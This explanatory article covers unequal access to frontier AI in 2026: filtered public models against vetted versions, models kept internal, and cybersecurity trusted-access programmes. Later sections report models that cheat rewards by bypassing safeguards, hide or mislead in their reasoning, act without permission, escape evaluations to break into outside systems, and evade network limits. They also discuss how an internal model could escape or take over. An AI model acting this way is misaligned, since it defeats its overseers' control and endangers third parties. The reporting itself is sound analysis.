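# Unequal access to frontier AI models: what institutions get and what the public gets

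## What tiered access is and how it arose

Tiered access means giving different classes of user different versions of an AI model, or the same version at different times and in different amounts. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. For several years the public could pay to use a model close to the best in existence, but since April 2026 that has often not been possible.

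Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (TecAdmin, 2026). Access to them is tiered: anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic states on its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that the two "are the same underlying model". They also have the same price.

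Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block certain requests. Fable's filters block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points), exploit writing and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Fable customer who asks for an exploit gets a reply from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, while a biologist gets one from Claude Opus 5. When a vetted laboratory or security team sends the same request to Mythos, the newest model answers it.

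### How people reach a model, and why each user costs computation

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and people use it in one of three ways. Most type into a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the computers of the company that developed the model, and the company bills them for what they use. With an open-weight model, users can also download the weights and run them on their own or rented machines.

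Downloading a model requires hardware to run it, although it sounds like the most equal of the three. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from access to it, because a developer may publish everything and still leave most people unable to run it. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Even when compressed, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers.

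Models read and write text in tokens, pieces a few characters long, and providers bill by the token. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Providers charge this way because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips must run a new calculation through its parameters for each one. Ten times as many users making the same requests need roughly ten times the chip time, though engineers can reduce this somewhat by processing requests together.

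An extra copy of ordinary software, such as a word processor, costs its maker almost nothing, so software companies want every customer they can find. In *Cut Off*, an essay on the coming scarcity of frontier AI, Anton Leicht argues that AI models are different because a new user competes with existing users for scarce chips. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, described a similar constraint to Michigan Public (2026), saying that the company introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable under heavy demand, not to raise revenue.

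Leicht also claims that efficiency gains will not solve the problem, because they make last year's capability cheap while each new frontier model costs more than the one before. In late 2026, Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the weaker Fable 5.1, which is some evidence against that claim. But a task may still cost more at a lower price per token, because a model that works on it for days can use far more tokens than its predecessor did.

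### Model gap and compute gap

Access to AI can be unequal in two senses. One is a model gap, the difference in capability between the best models that two parties can use. In April 2026, for example, companies on Anthropic's list of partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, but other companies could not buy access at any price.

A compute gap is a difference in how much computation two parties can use to run models, regardless of the models' quality. Suppose a student spends $40 on output from Fable 5.2 and a bank spends $1 million. The student gets a million tokens and the bank gets 25 billion. Both use the same model, so there is no model gap, but the bank can run thousands of copies, have them check one another's work and discard most of the output.

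The main reason to distinguish a compute gap from a model gap is that money closes only the first when the developer refuses to sell access to its model. The excluded party then has to wait, get permission or find a rival's model that is just as good. A single restriction can still produce some of each gap.

### Five sources of a gap

The most useful list of causes is in Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. Nardo uses "model access gap" for the difference in access between a frontier developer's employees and the outsiders who study or check its work, such as safety researchers and auditors. The post lists five mechanisms in order of expected severity.

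The top tier is non-release, where a developer keeps its best model for itself or supplies it only to a few partners, such as the military. Nardo wrote when this seemed to have become normal. Anthropic had put Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model, on sale on 9 June, but it then went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks under US export controls (Axios, *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, 2026). Nardo expected such models to return within weeks, and they did. Nardo also thought it plausible, with perhaps a 10% chance, that this generation would be the last that anyone could buy. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have since gone on general sale, which is some evidence against that possibility, although both belong to Anthropic's fifth generation.

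The next form of tiered access is delayed release, in which the public gets the model later. Axios reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners and selected organisations before releasing it more widely. Nardo thinks such delays mattered little before Mythos, because successive models differed so little that using the older one for a few more weeks was hardly a disadvantage.

That could change even if the delay stays the same. If U(T) is the uplift from the best model at time T, meaning the factor by which it speeds up a group's work, and δ is the delay, then the insider's advantage is U(T)/U(T−δ). This ratio stays constant if uplift grows exponentially, but if uplift grows faster than that, the ratio rises and the same three-month delay puts outsiders further behind every year. Nardo illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, which forecasts AI progress. In June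 2028 insiders work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind work about twice as fast. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84. These numbers come from a scenario in which AI automates its own development, and nobody has measured anything like them. Nardo also expects them to overstate the gap, since they describe software research and most outsiders do work that AI speeds up less.

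Third, developers put filters on the public model that probably do not bind their own staff. Nardo did not expect this to hurt outsiders much, partly because no safety researchers seemed to be complaining, but several did complain in the replies. One wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their team's research. Another, at the research organisation Forethought, wrote after only about five days of use that Fable regularly blocked ordinary strategy work. The replies are better evidence on this point than the post. The problem may have since shrunk. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security.

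Cost and rate limits also restrict how much people can use the models they have access to. Nardo expects frontier prices to rise but thinks philanthropic funders could pay for safety researchers' use if developers charged no markup. People without a funder would find the higher prices harder to afford.

The last mechanism is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a given model. Insiders can fine-tune a model (train it further on examples from their own field) and build software that gives it tools and memory, but outsiders often can't. Nardo ranks elicitation lowest, reasoning that a company will already have tuned its model hard for its own work and that much of the benefit should carry over to other people's work.

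Nardo deliberately left the general public, governments and rival developers out of the analysis. The mechanisms apply equally to them, but the ranking may not. For somebody on a free plan, price probably matters more than anything a company keeps in-house.

### Two hard cases

In June, independent testers of Fable 5 faced the question of whether a filtered version of the same weights is a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Vals AI, a testing firm, scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable's filters blocked and once with each refusal counted as a failure. The choice hardly changed Fable 5's score on the firm's overall index (75.14% against 74.92%). But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56%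 and its rank from second to 94th.

The filter therefore had almost no effect overall but a large effect in one field. However, the higher GPQA score includes Opus 4.8's answers, so it doesn't reflect what every customer would have got. Customers in Anthropic's own app, which switched to Opus automatically, would have lost very little, since Opus could answer most of the filtered questions. API customers who had not turned on the fallback would have got no answers to those questions. The effect of a filter on users depends on how often it triggers and how good the substitute model is.

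Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suggest that a filtered model is weaker on the requests its filter catches and the same on everything else. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and it attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For finding known software vulnerabilities, it reports 89.6% for Mythos and publishes no score for Fable. The gap between the models therefore affects a vulnerability researcher using Fable but not a novelist.

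In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to comparing Fable with Mythos. He argues that the public's real alternative to Fable was using Opus all of the time instead of roughly 5% of the time. This seems right as a judgment on whether Anthropic did its customers a favour. But the gap in access remains, since a customer can be better off than last month and still be behind a competitor with Mythos.

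A filter that users can't detect would be harder to classify. Anthropic at first planned one for requests about developing frontier AI, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable 5 would have answered these requests itself instead of passing them to another model, but Anthropic would have weakened the answers without telling users, through altered prompts, small trained add-ons to the weights or adjustments to the model's internal signals. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days, after strong criticism. Under the original plan, customers would have had a weaker model under the same name, with no way to measure the difference.

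Rate limits are the other hard case. Nardo counts them as a source of the model access gap, because somebody who can run a model for only ten minutes a day has less access than an employee. By the definitions above, though, a rate limit creates a compute gap, because the user gets fewer answers from the same model. Differences in speed are also compute gaps. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, but the model is no more capable.

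A usage limit becomes a model gap in two situations. First, some apps switch users to a smaller model once their allowance runs out, so they get worse answers as well as fewer. Second, an allowance can be too small for a task that cannot be split up. If a task takes a model three days of continuous work and the plan allows three hours, the user cannot get the result, however good the model is. In these cases, it is more useful to ask what the user could get done than to debate whether the restriction is a usage limit or a model gap.

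### From GPT-2 to April 2026

Developers held models back long before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that looks primitive today, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and made the full model's weights available to everyone that November, nine months after the announcement.

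In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, described a different arrangement called structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through an interface it controls. The developer can then watch for misuse, change the rules and cut users off, which it can't do once the weights are public. Solaiman and colleagues list the loss of monitoring and of the power to revoke access among developers' reasons for keeping models closed. Shevlane's concern was safety, but the same control makes tiers possible, because a company that has released the weights can no longer limit who uses the model.

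For some years companies made little use of that control. ChatGPT opened to the public for free in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4, released in 2023, required only a subscription. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, concluded in Knowledge at Wharton that an employee at Goldman Sachs had no better model than a child in Uganda, because Microsoft offered GPT-4 free through its Bing search engine in 169 countries.

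Many people were already using weaker models than they could have. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Mollick wrote that when he asked for a show of hands at his talks, almost everyone had used the free ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4. Mollick thought this explained why so many people were unimpressed by the technology. Those audience members could have paid for access to GPT-4 the same day.

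In April 2026, being able to pay stopped being enough to get access to some frontier models. On 7 April Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "our most capable frontier model to date", and limited access to a handful of organisations because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI then restricted its own cybersecurity model in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public Mythos-class model, Fable 5, arrived less than three months after Mythos Preview. Alongside it, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version of the same model for selected users with safeguards lifted in some areas. Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* described splitting one system into consumer and restricted versions as new.

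Leicht thinks these events reflect more than one company's caution, and points to the fear of misuse, the shortage of chips and a US government that is learning to treat access as leverage. He adds that developers have a commercial reason to limit access, because a rival that can buy it can train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. He predicted a queue in which the US security services come first, trusted American firms second and carefully screened companies third, while most others might never get full API access. By November, access had not become that restricted. Anthropic had opened Fable 5.2 to API customers alongside Mythos 5.2, and the main difference between the two was the filters.

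### The ladder of tiers

These developments leave five classes of user, here in rough order of the capability each can reach.

| Tier | What its members can use | What mainly holds them below the tier above |
|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Unreleased models, and released ones with fewer filters | |
| Governments and vetted organisations | Restricted models such as Mythos 5.2 | Non-release and delay |
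| Paying customers | The best model on general sale, such as Fable 5.2, within a budget or usage limit | Safeguards and, for some models, delay |
| Free users | What companies give away, usually a weaker model or a small allowance | Price |
| Users of open weights | Whatever developers have published | Developers keep their best weights private; hardware is expensive |

The access tiers differ greatly in size. Axios put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at more than 50 million out of more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen.

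The tiers are not strictly ordered, either. A business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without passing the cyber verification programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. People who run open weights, the lowest tier, usually have a less capable model than paying customers do, but they can fine-tune it freely and run it without an outside filter, and nobody can take it offline. For requests that Fable blocks, the weaker model may be more useful to them.

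## Models that stay inside the company

Developer staff have the most access because they can use models that nobody else can. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, before or without a release. Staff can give such a model any office task, but its most consequential use is AI research, where it writes code and runs experiments used to develop its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, mentions that a company may restrict even internal access to one group of staff.

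### Three kinds of unreleased model

Some unreleased models are waiting for release, and the public's disadvantage is a delay. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. By the start of August, OpenAI had given ten mathematical problems to what it called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

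Other models never go on sale. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after safety tests. It may not have held the model back for good, though. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company kept refining the underlying model for possible use in later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

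A research version is a model that its developer never meant to sell. In 2025 OpenAI built one that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The head of the small team behind it called it strictly a research project and said OpenAI would release nothing like it for months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. His colleague Noam Brown thought the technology could still become a product.

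Outsiders often can't tell which kind of model they are reading about, and a company can change its plans. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from a model it would not name. It said it was working to release the model but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

### Insiders' accounts

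The broadest claim that internal models are ahead comes from an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these models can safely go on sale. The article appeared on 24 November, when Fable 5.2 was two weeks old and GPT-6.2 Astra was even newer. If the sources were comparing the internal models with these two, the internal models were well ahead of very recent products.

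Mills's report is good evidence that the gap exists. Two dozen is a lot of anonymous sources, and the statements she quotes from the two companies do not dispute the claim. But the report is poor evidence of the gap's size, because she gives no test score to show what "far more powerful" means, and employees who are worried about a model are more likely to talk to a reporter than those who find it unremarkable.

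Staff normally know more than the public about what models can do. In a 2025 post that Willison reproduced, Brown wrote that at a frontier developer "you usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". He added that the olympiad result had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides evidence that outsiders can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since Riemann proposed it in 1859. It states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, is a complex number with real part 1/2. The function's zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

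Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of an ordinary paper, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so others could check his proof without first understanding it.

They did so within a day. A joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes the process. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Volunteers then used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Finally, they ran the exported proof through several checkers, some written by different programmers in different languages, so that a bug in any one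 checker would not matter.

This is strong evidence that the proof is correct and replaces early press reports that called the claim unverified. Understanding the proof will take longer. By December no journal had published a complete account for human readers, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

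Outsiders have checked the theorem, but the evidence about which model Alpöge used is much weaker, because a proof checker cannot identify the model that wrote a proof. The claim that the public could not have used the same model comes from the press. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted at the time that his announcement did not name the version. Mills later described the model as an unreleased "research" version. Anthropic declined to comment when Eisenstadt and Metz covered the announcement in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

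The proof also doesn't measure how far that model is ahead of Fable 5.2, because Alpöge, an expert, steered the work towards a promising approach and may have used far more computation than a customer could afford. A fair test would have him work with Fable 5.2 using the same amount of computation.

In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had the proof. Improvements to the model may have made the difference, or Alpöge's guidance and more computation may have been enough.

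### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's results cover far more of mathematics, but outsiders have checked them less thoroughly. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI said an average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

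If that figure is right, these manuscripts are better evidence of a model gap than the Riemann proof is. ChatGPT Pro is on general sale, and a subscriber could afford three hours of it but couldn't use the model that produced the manuscripts. However, the figure is OpenAI's own, and it seems to leave out the cost of the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company also withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one go as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

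The mathematics itself is sounder. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget wrote that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted had confirmed the results, but International Business Times wrote that they had not endorsed them, which fits better with the withdrawals.

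A lead in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The same model could still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding. Outsiders can't tell from the published results, because companies choose which of an internal model's achievements to announce.

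### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in some ways and worse in others. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in tests it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. But it gave up less often when a task became difficult, and Jain said that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

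The account comes from a named executive, so it is more reliable than a report from unnamed employees, but it is still the company's description of its own tests. The closest outside evidence concerns the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

Customers waited less than two months for a replacement. Bloomberg (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, with claims of better performance on complex professional work. OpenAI staff had a model that could finish more of its tasks, but customers may have been better off without it for many purposes.

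### Why a developer would keep a model

Safety is the reason companies give most openly. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because people might use it for cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself did. Vetting users can reduce deliberate misuse, but a model can still exceed its instructions when a trustworthy person is using it.

Developers also keep models internal because computing power is scarce. Chips that are answering customers' requests cannot train the next model or run experiments at the same time. Serving a very large model ties up more chips, because each token takes more computation. The developer may be better off keeping that model in-house and using its outputs to train a smaller one that is cheap enough to sell.

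Rivals can train their own models on a released model's outputs, which is called distillation. The copy is rarely as good as the original, but it costs much less to develop. Developers can watch for suspicious accounts and block them, but keeping the model inside the company is a surer defence because rivals then have no outputs to copy unless somebody leaks or steals them.

The last reason is that a model good at AI research may be worth more to the company for its own research than as a product. If it helps the company's engineers build a better model sooner, selling it gives competitors the same help. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that speeding up other developers is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, because it brings dangerous capabilities closer and shrinks the leader's head start. Its author still guesses that the benefits of release are greater, and suggests that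 filtering requests about frontier AI development could reduce the drawback. A shorter head start is also a drawback mainly for the leading company, and people who fear that one company will get too far ahead would consider it a benefit.

### Whether a company could afford it

Revenue and competition give companies reasons to release their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same business customers, so a company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing them to one that doesn't. Both also need investors. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in its November stock market debut, according to the Associated Press, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

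In a mid-2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter was very surprised by the suggestion that developers might soon stop releasing their best models. The commenter asked how developers could keep their revenue growing exponentially without selling better models. To the commenter, it seemed that developers might eventually make money from their models without selling tokens, but not for a long time.

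The original poster replied that growth could continue for a while on Mythos-class models, because many businesses had not yet adopted them. Investors could see the stronger models in private demonstrations. The government might also pay, or the companies might find new lines of business, as Amazon did after starting as a bookseller.

Another commenter described a middle course in which companies could keep improving the models they sell through further training and distillation, while keeping the largest model from the newest training run inside the company. Customers would see steady progress and falling prices but have no obvious way to tell that the gap between these models and the internal one was growing.

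Events since then fit the middle course fairly well. Mills' sources describe internal models far ahead of the products, and the products have kept improving. But outsiders would see much the same pattern if there were only an ordinary delay before release.

### The argument for internal-only use

Mills reports a debate at both companies, and among AI researchers more widely, about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The case for doing so needs four premises:

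1. Future models will be able to cause catastrophic harm if anyone can use them.
2. Developers will not be able to make those models safe enough to release.
3. The models will be much less dangerous if only the developer uses them.
4. Going without them will cost everyone else less than the harm that this prevents.

*Beware delaying public deployment* largely accepts that some future models could cause catastrophic harm, but rates the risk from Mythos-level models as quite low. Its author thinks delaying release reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run. Gradual public release lets people learn what models can do, and it gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Biology is a harder case than cybersecurity because defence is probably more difficult, although filters can block dangerous biology requests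 with less harm to defenders.

Some of Mills' sources think developers can fix the models' safety problems, and others want the companies to stop training new models. One problem they describe comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. The sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their written reasoning or make it misleading, and developers have relied on reading that reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

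If those sources are right, they weaken the claim that a model is much less dangerous inside the company. A developer that cannot monitor its model has the same problem when only staff use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models.

Two incidents in 2026 involved unreleased models, so withholding a release could not have prevented either. In the first, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the second, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got past network restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a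 half hours later.

Another risk builds up more slowly. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a company using one AI to develop a more capable one, then using that one to develop the next. If an early model has goals that its developers did not intend, it could pass them on to its successors. By the time anyone tests a much stronger successor for release, it may be too late to intervene. The same could happen if a few people at the company secretly gave the model goals that served their own interests.

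The post grants that keeping a model inside the company makes a takeover harder, because the model would need more capability to seize control from there than after a public release. But its author doubts that a company could keep a dangerous, superhuman model internal for long. The model might appear safe when it wasn't, influence the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. Thieves might steal its weights. Competition would also push the company to sell something so useful. This forecast concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so the 2026 incidents only partly support it.

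Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned in its April 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could lose control of a model by using it in AI research, and that a small group could gain great power without outsiders noticing. The report found little governance of internal deployment. It recommended rules on who may use an internal model and for what, a board to oversee that use, and disclosure of key information to selected outsiders, including governments.

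*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a long delay in public release lets AI advance faster than society can understand it or react. Its example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario written as a forecast, in which one company and a few senior officials watch AI improve very rapidly while the public has models that are months behind. Almost nobody else sees what is happening, which is part of why there is no effective response. A long delay would also deprive outsiders of tools for safety research and for coordinating with one another.

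The Riemann proof is a small example of how hard it is for outsiders to judge what frontier models can do. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters had put the chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026 at 10%. They might have given a different estimate if they'd had access to the internal models, though the proof may have surprised people at Anthropic too.

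As a compromise, a company could sell products built on a model without selling access to the model itself. Business Today, summarising Mills' article, describes limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. For example, a company could offer a tool that proves theorems and refuses all other requests. Customers would get some of the benefit, but they could not explore what else the model can do, and that kind of exploration is how the public learns what is coming. *Beware delaying public deployment* offers the guess that even giving a few partners access to a model misses most of the benefits of a public release.

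The post tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model. This is close to the view of the insiders who want to stop training new models, because a model too dangerous to release may also be too dangerous to build. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the author would reverse the usual order and give the public a model before the company uses it to develop the next one.

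## Models reserved for governments and vetted organisations

Through trusted access programmes, developers give users they have vetted a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. The best-documented programmes concern cybersecurity, where repairing software and breaking into it require much the same skills.

### How a trusted-access programme works

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the first members, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. They could use the model for defensive security work and were to share what they learned with the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also admitted roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Red Hot Cyber, the company offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

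Most security teams now have to apply for access. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers as of late 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to organisations and to individuals on any paid plan. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, and organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

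Red Team Access, for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, requires much more evidence. An in-house team needs qualified staff or published work, as well as proof of an established security programme, such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A specialist firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Members must also run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. Decisions are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has made the wait longer.

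Specialized Access covers attack tests on systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews each application for this access with the US government and sets no deadline for the review.

On most business plans, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to particular staff. The model then stops blocking most of the work that the tier covers, though Anthropic warns that some permitted requests will still fail. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier. The biology filters also stay on, and life scientists who want them lifted must apply to a separate programme.

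Members give up some privacy in return. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, people review the flags, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, who may not prompt it themselves or see its raw output.

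OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak, which in June supplied a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of the model on 22 June. On 10 August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity.

Under the current rules on OpenAI's help page, individuals can apply only for Blue, and governments have their own application form. The filters stay at their normal setting until an approved user turns Daybreak on for a request. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires another approval besides Red, and API customers can reach it only from internet addresses they have registered.

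| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2 for authorised attacks and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Mythos 5.2 for attack tests on critical infrastructure |
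| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber and, with separate approval, GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's product page says that Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations, but the Defense Access rules also let an individual researcher who passes the identity check use the model for defensive work, paying with usage credits on the cheaper Pro plan. Access was narrower in April, when Anthropic picked about fifty organisations.

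### What vetted users gain

Vetted users mostly gain permission to make requests that the models would refuse from the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models comply with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red members can use, complied with 95.0%.

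Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filters outside the model. OpenAI also trained Sol itself to refuse some requests, and it still refuses them for Blue members. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. The 2.0% is weak evidence of how well Blue handles everyday defensive work, such as responding to a break-in, because OpenAI built this test around the kind of work Red is meant for.

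GPT-5.6-Cyber was not clearly more skilled than Sol. OpenAI found that it did better on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. On a harder exploitation test, Sol did best within the standard number of steps. GPT-6 Cyber may have a larger lead over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claims it does better on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

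Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are similarly mixed. It scored 89.6% on known vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards off. However, Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models are roughly level on its other evaluations of this skill. Help Net Security reports that an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. At least one other model must therefore have found each of the remaining bugs.

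A security team without approval lags behind approved teams mainly because the models available to it refuse to do the work. A developer can close that gap in a day by changing a setting.

### From April to November 2026

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On the same day the White House published an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order sets up a voluntary preview in which developers show the US government certain "covered models" before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered.

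RUSI does not object to governments examining models before release. The EU's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but the AI Act sets out those powers publicly. Under the American order, outsiders cannot see which capabilities trigger a preview, so they cannot judge whether the government applies the threshold consistently.

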